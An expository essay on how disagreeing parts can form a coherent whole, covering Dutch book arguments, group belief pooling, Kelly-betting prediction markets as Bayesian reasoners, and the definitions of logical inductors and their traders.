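# Coherence from ensembles of bettors: logical-induction traders and Pareto-optimal policies for disagreeing principals

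## What would it mean for disagreeing parts to form a coherent whole?

In decision theory, a set of beliefs is coherent if no combination of bets, at the prices those beliefs imply, would lose the holder money however the world turns out. Philosophers first applied this standard to individuals, but it applies just as well to things with parts, such as a company with a divided board, a couple with a joint bank account, or a computer program that pools the forecasts of many smaller programs. Each part may be sensible on its own, but the whole can still lose money because one part buys at a high price what another sells at a low one.

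Two constructions combine disagreeing parts into a coherent whole. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices on mathematical sentences, set so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. A Pareto-optimal policy is a rule for how an agent acts on behalf of several parties with different beliefs and goals.

### Probabilities as prices

A share pays $1 if a sentence A is true and nothing if A is false. Someone who would buy the share at any price up to $0.60, and sell it at any price of $0.60 or more, treats A as 60% likely. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey linked belief to betting this way in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further in *La prévision* (1937) by identifying degrees of belief with betting prices. He also introduced the betting sense of the word "coherent".

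Suppose a person prices A at $0.60 and not-A at $0.50. A bookie sells her one share of each for $1.10. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so she collects $1 and loses $0.10 whether or not A is true. The bookie doesn't need to know anything about A. If her prices were $0.60 and $0.30, the bookie would buy both shares from her for $0.90 and collect the $1 himself. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her two prices add up to exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book.

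The same trick enforces all the basic axioms of probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Prices cannot be negative, a share in a certain truth must cost $1, and if A and B cannot both be true, a share in "A or B" must cost as much as a share in A plus a share in B. If "A or B" costs less, the bookie buys it and sells A and B separately. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and he keeps the difference in price.

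In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms. Each bet has an average gain of zero under her own probabilities, so any finite sum of them does too, but a sum that lost money in every case would have an average gain below zero.

Incoherence can be harder to see than in a pair of prices that add up to $1.10. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, describe a man who is 40% confident that a Mars rover will launch and 60% confident that it will land. Each figure is reasonable on its own, but a rover that lands must have launched. A bookie can therefore pay him $45 for his promise to pay $100 if it launches, and charge him $55 for a promise to pay him $100 if it lands. He loses at least $10 whatever happens.

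He could refuse to bet. He might even profit, since a friendly bookie could reverse every trade and hand him a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". The usual explanation of what is wrong with him, which goes back to Ramsey, is that the money only illustrates a fault in how he values things: his choice depends on how the options are presented to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts a version of this answer but notes that it assumes people's degrees of belief govern which bets they regard as fair, which is already a good part of what the argument set out to establish.

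Coherence is even harder to achieve in mathematics. Suppose a share pays $1 if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and someone who has never heard that the theorem has been proved would sell one for $0.90. She faces a certain loss of $0.10, though she has done nothing foolish. To be fully coherent, she would have to know every logical consequence of what she already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses a weaker standard, which rules out only exploitation by strategies that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

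### What the parts believe and what they want

Choosing an action requires aims as well as beliefs. A prior is the set of probabilities that a person or program holds before the observations in question. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much the person wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Under the standard theory, a person should pick the action with the highest expected utility.

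Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, give an example in which everyone has the same utility function and only the probabilities differ. The board members of a firm called Acme all want it to make money, and they are considering an anvil factory that would earn $10,000 if it succeeded and lose $11,000 if it failed. Half the board gives it a 2/3 chance of success, and so expects to gain $3,000. The other half gives it a 1/3 chance and expects to lose $4,000, so the board cannot agree on how to vote.

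Economists' minimal test for an arrangement among people who differ is Pareto optimality, which means that no alternative would make one person better off without making another worse off. When people have different priors, each judges "better off" by their own. Suppose Alice thinks A is 70% likely, Bob thinks it is 40% likely, and both care only about money. If Alice pays Bob $0.55 for a share that pays $1 if A is true, each expects to gain $0.15. Not trading is therefore not Pareto optimal, even though the trade creates no wealth and one of them will lose money on it.

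### A bookie between Alice and Bob

If a bookie gets to them first, he buys a share in A from Bob at $0.40 and sells one to Alice at $0.70.

| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
| Bob | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Alice and Bob together | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Bookie | +$0.30 | +$0.30 |

Alice and Bob are each coherent, and each accepted a bet that was fair at his or her own price, but together they are certain to lose $0.30. *Should we agree?* (2022) points out that a bookie can profit from two inconsistent prices in the same way whether one person holds both or two people hold one each, so the argument against the pair has the same structure as the argument against one incoherent person.

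This does not show that Alice and Bob did anything wrong. The philosopher David Christensen made this point in 1991 with a story that Easwaran and Stern retell. He thinks rain is 25% likely, his wife thinks it is 50% likely, and a bookie who bets with each of them separately takes $1 from the couple whether or not it rains. Christensen thought it obvious that spouses may disagree about the weather. He concluded that sure losses spread over several sets of beliefs prove nothing about rationality, including when the sets are one person's beliefs on different days. Darrell Rowbottom replied that it would be odd for a couple who share money and can talk to each other to let this go on, and that he consults his own wife before he invests their savings.

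Easwaran and Stern side mostly with Rowbottom, and they think the pressure to cohere exists only when the members share something they value and can coordinate. Their clearest example is a pair of congressmen from one party. Paul thinks the stock market has a 2/3 chance of rising, and he takes a step that gains the party one point in the polls if the market rises and loses it two if the market falls. Mitch thinks the chance of a rise is only 1/3, and he takes a step with the opposite payoffs. The party loses a point either way, which the two could have prevented by talking. If Mitch belonged to the other party, he would have no reason to mind the loss. If he were a donor legally barred from planning strategy with Paul, the loss would be unfortunate, but neither man would have been irrational. This seems right, and it fits the case of Alice and Bob, who have shared money for the bookie to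 take if they are partners in a firm but not if they are strangers.

The bookie also needs each of them to trade at the stated price without considering the other, which they may not do. *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* describes a game with coloured hats in which a bookie sells a group, before the light goes on, a $3 bet that pays $4 if a certain statement about the hats is true. Once the light is on, at least one player thinks the statement only 50% likely, and the bookie offers $2 for the same bet. The bookie would make a sure $1 if that player sold, but a rational player with that belief would not volunteer to sell, whether they cared about their own winnings or the group's.

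### Two remedies

The parts can prevent a bookie from profiting from their disagreement by betting with one another first. Alice buys from Bob, and from anyone else who will sell, until the market has a single price at which offers to buy match offers to sell. Alice and Bob may still disagree, but an outsider now faces one price for A, so he cannot buy it at $0.40 and sell it at $0.70. A logical inductor works on this principle, with computer programs in place of people.

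The other way is to bind the parts to a joint policy, a rule that specifies what a single agent will do on their behalf after every possible history of observations and actions. Nobody has to change their mind about A. Paul and Mitch could keep their opinions of the stock market and agree on which of the two steps the party will take.

Easwaran and Stern doubt that a plan can do without shared beliefs. People making a plan do not know which options they will meet later, so they need to agree on how much possible loss to accept for a given possible gain, which amounts to agreeing on a probability. This doubt applies more strongly to politicians, who cannot list every contingency, than to the idealised policies of decision theory, which cover every contingency by definition. Even with such policies, the parties must agree on how much weight to give each one's expected utility, and a theorem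 shows that each party's influence then depends on how well its prior predicted events as they unfold.

### Beliefs, choices and time

"Coherent" can describe beliefs at one moment, choices, or a way of changing one's mind, and coherence in one does not guarantee coherence in the others.

A person can have inconsistent beliefs without making harmful choices. Easwaran and Stern borrow a case from the philosopher David Lewis, of a man who believes that the main street of his town runs east to west, that the railway runs north to south, and that the two are parallel. He uses the first belief to get around town and the second to reach other cities, and he never needs both at once. Conversely, a person with flawless probabilities may prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and pay a cent for each swap around the circle until her money is gone. A person's choices are coherent only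 if a single utility function and a single prior would together account for all of them.

Coherence also constrains how probabilities change over time. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, a person who learns E should set her new probability for A to her old probability for "A and E" divided by her old probability for E. Someone who puts the launch of the rover at 40% and its landing at 30% should therefore put the landing at 75% once she learns it has launched. If a bookie knows she will put it at 50% instead, the bookie can sell her a bet on the landing at $75 per $100, to be called off if there is no launch, and buy it back for $50 after the launch. She then loses $25 if the rover launches, and a small side bet on the launch spreads that loss so that she loses in every case. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen observed that this works only if her deviant rule is fixed in advance,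 because a bookie can't plan around a change of mind that nobody could foresee.

Russell and colleagues describe a firm, Acme, that loses money because its board follows a written procedure. The board adopts the obvious compromise of acting on the average of its members' probabilities. Acme is considering an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the board gives the anvils a 2/3 chance of success and the balloons 1/3, and the other half gives the reverse. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of that at 5/9 and expects a profit of about $560, so Acme buys. The anvils fail. The broker then offers, for $18,000, a bet that pays $37,000 if the balloons fail too. The average probability of that is 1/2, which gives an expected profit of $500, so Acme buys again. It has now paid $38,000 and will receive $37,000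 whether or not the balloons succeed. Had the anvils succeeded, the broker would have offered a second bet that paid if the balloons succeeded too, and Acme would have lost the same $1,000. Even if she had announced the whole scheme beforehand, the board's rule would have required it to buy both bets.

The averaged probabilities were coherent on each day, but the board went wrong by taking a fresh average after the news. If it had averaged once, over all four combinations of success and failure, and then conditioned on the failure of the anvils, it would have given the balloons a 5/9 chance of success and turned down the second bet. The result is above 1/2 because conditioning gives more weight to the members who had expected the anvils to fail, and those members also believed in the balloons. A fresh average does not adjust the weights in this way.

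A group that passes all these tests may still be wrong about the world. Easwaran and Stern show that, on the usual measures of accuracy, two people who disagree could always improve their combined score by moving to some common figure. One such measure, the Brier score, penalises a probability by the square of its distance from the truth, counted as 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. With Alice at 0.70 and Bob at 0.40, their penalties total 0.45 if A is true and 0.65 if it is false. If both move to 0.55, the totals fall to 0.405 and 0.605. But if A is true, the compromise moves Alice further from the truth and raises her own penalty from 0.09 to about 0.20. A common price of $0.01 would have protected the pair from the bookie equally well, but it would have been a terrible forecast.

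The tests don't restrict aims either. Choices pass if they fit any utility function, so a board that cared only about ruining a rival could pass every test.

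## How can a market of bettors act like one Bayesian reasoner?

The simplest market of this kind has one yes-or-no question at a time and a fixed group of bettors, each with a probability and some money. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) showed that if all the bettors stake their money by a rule called Kelly betting, the market's prices match the probabilities of a single person who follows Bayes' rule. That person multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

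### How much to stake

Suppose Alice now gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and a share that pays $1 on "yes" costs $0.60. She expects each dollar she spends on shares to return $1.50 on average, so she would maximize her expected profit by spending all her money. But a single "no" would then leave her with nothing, and by her own estimate she would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten such questions.

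In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a Kelly bettor never risks everything on an answer she is not certain of. With probability 1, she will eventually become richer than someone with the same beliefs who bets differently.

The Kelly rule is easiest to state when bettors can buy both "yes" and "no" shares. Let a "yes" share cost m and a "no" share cost 1 − m. A Kelly bettor with wealth w who assigns probability p to "yes" spends pw on "yes" shares and (1 − p)w on "no" shares, whatever the price. Her wealth becomes pw/m if the outcome is "yes" and (1 − p)w/(1 − m) if it is "no".

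To see why this is the best she can do, let a be her wealth after "yes" and b her wealth after "no". She can choose any a and b with ma + (1 − m)b = w. An extra dollar after "yes" costs her m now and adds p/a to her expected log wealth. An extra dollar after "no" costs 1 − m and adds (1 − p)/b. At the best choice, the two gains per dollar spent are equal, so p/(ma) = (1 − p)/((1 − m)b). Combining this with the budget equation gives a = pw/m and b = (1 − p)w/(1 − m).

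With $50, Alice spends $45 on 75 "yes" shares and $5 on 12.5 "no" shares. A "yes" share and a "no" share together always pay $1, so her 12.5 pairs are equivalent to $12.50 in cash. Her real bet is the other 62.5 "yes" shares, which cost $37.50, three quarters of her wealth. The usual form of Kelly's formula, (p − m)/(1 − m), gives the same fraction.

### The price that clears the market

Bob also has $50, and he gives "yes" a probability of 0.3. He spends $15 on "yes" and $35 on "no". At prices of $0.60 for "yes" and $0.40 for "no", this buys him 25 "yes" shares and 87.5 "no" shares. Together, Alice and Bob hold 100 shares of each kind, so the $100 they paid exactly covers the payout whether the answer is "yes" or "no". If both prices had been $0.50, they would have held 120 "yes" shares and 80 "no" shares, and the auctioneer running the market would have lost $20 if the answer was "yes".

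The same reasoning gives the price, m, for any number of bettors. Bettor i has wealth w_i and probability p_i, and the wealths sum to 1. After a "yes", the auctioneer owes the sum of all the w_i p_i, divided by m, and has exactly 1 to pay it with. So m must equal the sum of the w_i p_i, which also makes the payout after a "no" equal 1. The price is therefore the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. For Alice and Bob, that is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

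### Wealth in the place of probability

When the answer comes in, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave that answer and divided by the answer's price. After a "yes", Alice has $50 × 0.9/0.6 = $75 and Bob has $50 × 0.3/0.6 = $25. If each gives "yes" the same probability as before on the next question, the price of "yes" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

| Answers so far | Alice | Bob | Next price of "yes" |
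|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $50.00 | $0.60 |
| Yes | $75.00 | $25.00 | $0.75 |
| Yes, yes | $90.00 | $10.00 | $0.84 |
| Yes, yes, no | $56.25 | $43.75 | $0.6375 |

A person who never bets can get the same numbers as the table by using Bayes' rule. She thinks that either Alice's probabilities or Bob's are right, with even odds between them, so she gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. After seeing a "yes", she raises the probability that Alice is right to 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.75. Her prior corresponds to the bettors' initial shares of the wealth, her updated probabilities to their shares after the bet, and her overall probability of "yes" to the price. Alice and Bob never change their own probabilities, so the price changes only because wealth moves between them.

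Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 bettors of equal starting wealth, whose fixed beliefs they drew at random between 0 and 1. The bettors traded on 150 successive questions, each with a 0.5 chance of "yes". The price stayed very close to the running frequency of "yes" answers. After 15 questions, 10 of which had the answer "yes", the richest bettors were those with beliefs near 2/3. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6, which a statistician would compute from the same 15 answers if they began by treating every value of the unknown chance as equally likely. The price was approximately equal to the mean of that distribution, 11/17, or about 0.65.

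### The regret bound

If one of the bettors has the correct probabilities, Bayes' rule is the right way to learn. Often none does, and a second result covers that case by comparing the market's prices with the forecasts of whichever bettor did best.

The comparison uses log loss, which is the natural logarithm of 1/q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is 0 for a forecaster who was certain of the right answer and about 0.69 for one who gave it a probability of 0.5.

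Follow one bettor through T questions. On question t, let q_t be the probability the bettor gave to the actual answer and m_t the price of that answer. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by q_t/m_t. Wealth at the end of one question is wealth at the start of the next, so when the T multiplications are strung together all the intermediate amounts cancel:

final wealth / initial wealth = (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_T) / (m_1 × m_2 × … × m_T)

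The logarithm of the right-hand side is the market's total log loss minus the bettor's. No bettor can end with more than all the money, so final wealth is at most 1, and therefore

market's loss − bettor's loss ≤ ln(1 / initial wealth share).

In the run "yes, yes, no", the actual answers had prices of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.16. Their product is 0.072, which makes the market's loss 2.63. Alice's probabilities multiply to 0.081, for a loss of 2.51, and Bob's to 0.063, for a loss of 2.76. The market's loss exceeds Alice's by 0.12, well below the limit of ln 2, or 0.69.

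With 100 equally rich bettors, the limit is ln 100, or about 4.6. It doesn't grow with the number of questions, so over 1,000 questions the prices lose to the best bettor by an average of less than 0.005 per question. The proof makes no assumption about where the answers come from, so the limit holds even if an adversary picks them to make the prices look bad. But the limit is only relative to the best bettor, so if all 100 forecast badly, the prices may be bad too.

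### Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake

Professional gamblers often stake a fixed fraction of the amount Kelly's formula gives, because the full amount makes their wealth swing too much or because they don't fully trust their own probabilities. Beygelzimer and colleagues justified this habit by showing that someone who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose probability is λp + (1 − λ)m, a weighted average of her own probability p and the market price m. If she treats her opinion as based on t past trials and the market's as based on t′, the appropriate fraction is t/(t + t′).

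The clearing price is still a weighted average, but each bettor's weight is now wealth times λ. If Alice halves her stake and Bob does not, the price of the first question falls from $0.60 to $0.50. If both halve their stakes, the price stays at $0.60, but a "yes" leaves Alice with $62.50 of the $100 instead of $75.

Money therefore moves more slowly, but the price in the simulation was less steady. With 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price was still swinging after 150 questions, long after the frequency of "yes" answers had settled near 0.5. The price followed a discounted frequency, in which each answer counted for 4% less with every question that passed, so an answer 17 questions old had half the influence of a new one. The researchers picked the 4% by hand to fit the curve and had no proof that it should work. Wealth was also more evenly spread than it would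 have been under Bayes' rule.

In theory, a rational bettor among other rational bettors should set λ to zero, because the price already reflects everything the others know. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that people trade anyway, and that deferring to the crowd is often wise. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, for example, the plain average of all the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. They suggest that a bettor learn λ by treating herself and the market as two forecasters, giving each half the weight at first and then shifting weight towards whichever does better. Since agreeing with the market means not betting, this amounts to keeping half her money idle and betting the rest by Kelly's rule. She can never lose more than half her wealth, and she always has at least half of what full Kelly betting would have earned her.

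### Why fixed weights fail

Acme's board lost $1,000 because it averaged its members' opinions again after the anvils had failed. Different weights would not have solved the problem. Russell and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights agrees with conditionalization only when one member has all the weight.

Conditioning a weighted average of opinions on news generally changes the weights. Suppose member i has weight a_i and the group learns A. Before the news, the group's probability for "A and B" was the sum over members of a_i × P_i(A) × P_i(B given A). Dividing this sum by the group's probability for A gives its new probability for B. The result is an average of the members' new opinions, in which member i's weight is a_i × P_i(A), divided by the sum of that product over all members. This is also the formula for wealth after a bet on A. The old weights remain correct only if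 every member with nonzero weight gave A the same probability, so a rule meant for all possible opinions can't keep them fixed.

When Acme's anvils failed, the weights of the board's two halves should have moved from 1/2 each to 1/3 for the half that believed in the anvils and 2/3 for the other half. That gives the balloons a chance of 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9, the same as averaging once and then conditioning. If the members had settled Kelly bets with each other on the anvils, each half's share of the wealth would have equaled its weight.

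*Groupthink* also proves that, for a group of two, no rule can agree with conditionalization, treat both members alike, and always keep a probability on which the two agree. A market in which Alice and Bob start with $50 each appears to do all three. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only rules that compute the group's probabilities from the members' current opinions. Neither Alice nor Bob changes their opinions after the first "yes", yet the price rises from $0.60 to $0.75. The price also depends on their wealth, which records past forecasts that their current opinions don't contain.

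A group that keeps no such record can still agree with conditionalization, but it needs a different kind of average. Under the geometric rule, the group takes its members' probabilities for each complete possibility, raises each to a fixed power, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. News that rules out some possibilities leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, so the group gets the same result whether it pools first or updates first.

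The drawback is that the group sometimes overrules a unanimous opinion. Applied to Acme with equal powers, the rule gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4. The chance of exactly one success is then 1/2, although every member puts it at 5/9. The board turns down the first bet and avoids the trap. But when the anvils fail, the rule gives the balloons a 1/2 chance of success, as if both halves of the board had forecast the anvils equally well. This seems a worse way to learn than the market's, at least where past forecasts are a guide to future ones.

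Which powers to use depends on who learns the news. Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* distinguishes six kinds of group Bayesianism by how widely the news spreads and whether the group assigns it a probability. A group might, for example, have probabilities for rain but none for what the radio will forecast. It can still update on the forecast by using how likely that forecast would be in each kind of weather. Like Russell and colleagues, Dietrich considers only rules that work from current opinions. The table shows which of these rules remain under mild conditions, such as there being some possibility that everyone gives a positive probability.

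| Who learns the news | News the group has a probability for | Any news, including news it has no probability for |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Geometric, with at least one power above zero | Geometric, with powers that add up to 1 |
| One member | Geometric, with every power above zero | Geometric, with every power equal to 1 |
| Any subgroup | Geometric, with every power above zero | No rule works |

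Ordinary averaging does not appear in the table. The last column is inconsistent because shared evidence should count once, while separate evidence should add up. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* gives a coin example. Two people start with the same open mind about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they pool their opinions about the bias with powers of 1/2, they get what one person would believe after 50 heads in 100 tosses, which throws away half the data. Powers of 1 would give the right answer, equivalent to 100 heads in 200 tosses. But if both had watched the same 100 tosses, powers of 1 would count each toss twice.

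A market of Kelly bettors handles public answers correctly but not private news. Suppose that before the first question closes, Bob alone learns that the answer is "no". He bets all his money on "no", but the price of "yes" falls only to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45. A group that had conditioned on his discovery would assign "yes" a probability of zero.

### What the match with Bayes' rule requires

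The bettors must maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) studies a wider family of utility functions. Bettors with these utilities still stake in proportion to wealth, but they may be more or less cautious than logarithmic bettors. Wealth still follows Bayes' rule, but with "effective beliefs" that depend on the price as well as on each bettor's opinion. A more cautious bettor's effective belief lies between their opinion and the price. For a less cautious bettor, it lies beyond the opinion, further from the price. If Alice and Bob maximised the expected value of −1/wealth, a more cautious utility, their effective beliefs would be about 0.80 and 0.46. The price would be about $0.63, and a "yes" would leave Alice with about 63% of the money.

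Using bettors more cautious than logarithmic ones needn't make the forecasts worse. When Storkey and colleagues built markets out of machine-learning classifiers, varied groups of the more cautious bettors predicted better on standard benchmarks than logarithmic bettors did. Bayes' rule is meant to find the one correct model, and a blend of models can predict better when none of them is correct.

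With other utility functions, the market no longer matches a Bayesian reasoner at all. Bettors with exponential utility stake the same amount however rich they are, so the price is a geometric average of their opinions and a good forecaster gains no influence by winning. Kets, Pennock and colleagues point out in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that if bettors care only about expected profit, the price is a quantile of their beliefs and may be far from the average.

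The derivation also assumes that bettors ignore their own effect on the price. This is reasonable when there are many bettors, but less plausible when two people each hold half the money, because Alice could get a better price by pretending to be less sure than she is.

The set of bettors must also be fixed in advance, because the regret bound relies on a constant total of wealth, divided before the first question. If a forecaster joins later with new money, the bound does not apply to her for questions already settled, and her money dilutes everyone else's influence. The market could start with an infinite list of bettors if their shares add up to 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The regret bound for the kth bettor is then k × ln 2, so prices may take a long time to catch up with a good forecaster far down the list. A bettor who gave zero probability to something that happened is bankrupt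 for good, just as a refuted hypothesis stays at zero probability under Bayes' rule.

Finally, the bets have to settle. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) extends the market to forecasts that change while bets are still open, by valuing each bettor's holdings at the current price. In its example, two people with $50 each forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. One gives the home team an 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% chance of winning, and the other gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. If the home team wins, their average Brier scores are identical. But each time they disagree, the first forecaster moves to the second's number a quarter later, and he loses $9.45 to the second whichever team wins.

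Beuoy also simulated 10,000 games of a sport like volleyball, comparing a correct model of the score with one that overreacted to recent points. The correct model finished richer in 96% of games but had the lower average log loss in only 73%. Log loss was more reliable when the correct model gave one team a 53% chance of winning each point and the other model gave it 50%. The correct model then had the lower log loss in 81% of games and finished richer in 76%.

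With open bets, though, wealth is no longer exactly a posterior probability given the events that have occurred. The slower forecaster lost about $5 when he cut his figure from 80% to 50% after the first quarter. Suppose his model had given that quarter's score a 30% chance, and his rival's had given it 15%. Bayes' rule would have doubled the odds of his model against his rival's, but the two could bet only on who would win the game. Wealth tracks the evidence only if forecasters can bet on the evidence itself and those bets are paid out. A bet on a basketball game is settled the same evening, but a bet on an unproved mathematical sentence may stay open for centuries, and some such sentences can be neither proved nor refuted.

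## What is a logical inductor, and what counts as exploiting one?

A person can be unsure what a computer program will print for two reasons. She may not know its input, which may have depended on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know the program and its input but not have worked out the result, for example because the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. She could eventually work out the digit just by thinking, but not how the coin landed. Garrabrant and colleagues call her uncertainty about the digit logical uncertainty.

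### Why the old test asks too much

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. Its axioms require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because a truth of arithmetic follows from anything. Anyone who obeys the axioms must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. The Dutch book test has the same fault, as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 and as the share in Fermat's Last Theorem illustrated.

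Philosophers know this as the problem of logical omniscience. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson repeats Robert Stalnaker's complaint that if people knew everything that follows from what they know, they could never learn anything by thinking over familiar facts, which is most of what philosophers do. Aaronson also objects to representing a person's knowledge as a list of the sentences she happens to believe, with no requirement that it include their consequences, because the list doesn't explain how or why she knows things. Someone who knows that grass is green also knows that it isn't pink, but she may not know a consequence that takes difficult mathematics to find.

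A faster computer would not remove the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that no computable probabilities fit all the consequences of a sound theory rich enough for arithmetic. If some did, a program could go through all the sentences in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable given the choices so far. The kept sentences would form a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic that a computer could list, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

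In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a looser standard, under which "A implies B" constrains a person's probabilities only once she has established the implication. This is more realistic, but it leaves open what her probabilities should be beforehand. Someone who was 99% sure that every digit of pi she hadn't yet calculated was a 7 might meet this standard, but she would still be reasoning badly.

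### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the Dutch book test but limit what the bookies can compute.

"Logical Induction" defines a market as a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The list for day n gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. Any program that outputs such lists will do, even if no people are trading. One can picture an owner who must buy or sell any number of shares at the posted prices. The definition doesn't require the prices to be sensible, so a market may price both A and not-A at $0.90.

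Dividing time into days distinguishes what a reasoner has already worked out from what she could work out with more time. Most people can see at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count the ones in a longer sum. Each day's price list records only the opinions she has reached by that day.

Proofs come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that publishes a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, by day n the process has published exactly those theorems of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, that have proofs of at most n characters. Every correct statement about a digit of pi eventually appears, but one about a digit far into the expansion may take a very long time.

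A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence the deductive process has published by then true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". On an early day, a plausible world can make both "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of pi is an 8" true, because ruling that out takes arithmetic as well as the rules for "and" and "not". As the deductive process publishes more theorems, fewer worlds remain plausible.

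### Traders

A trader is a program that outputs a formula each day. The formula turns the history of prices, including that day's, into orders to buy and sell shares. A trader may sell shares it doesn't own. It starts with no money, and the definition doesn't limit its debts.

The Kelly bettors of the previous section each had a probability for every question, but a trader doesn't need one. For example, a trader can compare the price of A with the price of "not not-A". If A costs $0.40 and "not not-A" costs $0.46, it buys 0.06 of a share in A and sells 0.06 of a share in "not not-A". The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps $0.0036. It can do this without knowing what A means. Garrabrant and colleagues think their approach works partly because each trader can correct one small inconsistency without forecasting anything.

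The formulas may use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division in which the divisor is always at least 1. These operations make a trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so a small enough change in a price makes only a small change in what the trader buys or sells.

A trader is efficiently computable if it writes its formula for day n within a number of steps polynomial in n, so its time limit grows each day. The limit applies only to writing the formula, and the sentences in it may concern far longer computations. For example, a trader can quickly write an order for shares in "the digit of pi at position 10^n is a 7", even when nobody could calculate that digit by day n.

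### A sentence about its own price

Continuity matters because the traders' orders depend on the prices, and the prices must be set to account for those orders. The clearest example of this difficulty is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below $0.50". It can be written in arithmetic using Gödel's methods for self-reference, because a program computes the prices and arithmetic can describe programs.

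If the price on day n is below $0.50, the sentence is true and each share will pay $1, so traders should buy. If the price is $0.50 or more, the sentence is false and the shares are worthless, so traders should sell. If a trader bought one share at any price below $0.50 and sold one at any other price, there would be no price at which that trader stopped trading.

A continuous trader can't switch so abruptly. It might buy a whole share at $0.49 or less, smaller fractions as the price rises (three quarters of a share at $0.4925), and nothing at $0.50, then sell growing fractions up to a whole share at $0.51. At $0.50 it places no order, so the market can post that price, even though the sentence is then false and selling would have been profitable. If the trader instead switched from buying to selling at $0.495, the market could post $0.495, and the trader would fail to buy even though the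 sentence is then true. Every continuous rule that buys at some prices and sells at others must place no order at some price in between, so in effect the trader can distinguish prices only to a limited precision.

The more steeply a trader's formula responds to price, the narrower the range of prices it cannot exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence with one sentence for each day, saying that its own price that day will be below $0.50. They prove that a logical inductor's price for each day's sentence on that day approaches $0.50 as the sequence goes on. If the sentences say $0.80 instead, the price approaches $0.80. The price may fall just above or just below the threshold, and no efficient trader can keep profiting from guessing which.

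### A floor but no ceiling

The forecasters in the previous section had to wait for their bets to settle. A trader in mathematical sentences might wait forever, so the definition of exploitation values its holdings in every world that is still plausible. Its net worth in a world is the cash it has received minus the cash it has paid, plus $1 for every share it holds in a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for every such share it has sold. Let T_i be the trade on day i and W(T) the value of a trade T in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

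{ W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n) : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 11. The trader's lowest plausible net worth is −$5, on day 10, when it has paid for ten shares that might still be worthless. From day 11 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $5.50 ahead that day and gains another $0.50 every day after, forever.

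A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Let A and B be two sentences that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, although it can prove "A or B". A trader buys ten shares in A at $0.20 and ten in B at $0.30, for $5 in all.

| A | B | Trader's net worth |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | +$15 |
| True | False | +$5 |
| False | True | +$5 |
| False | False | −$5 |

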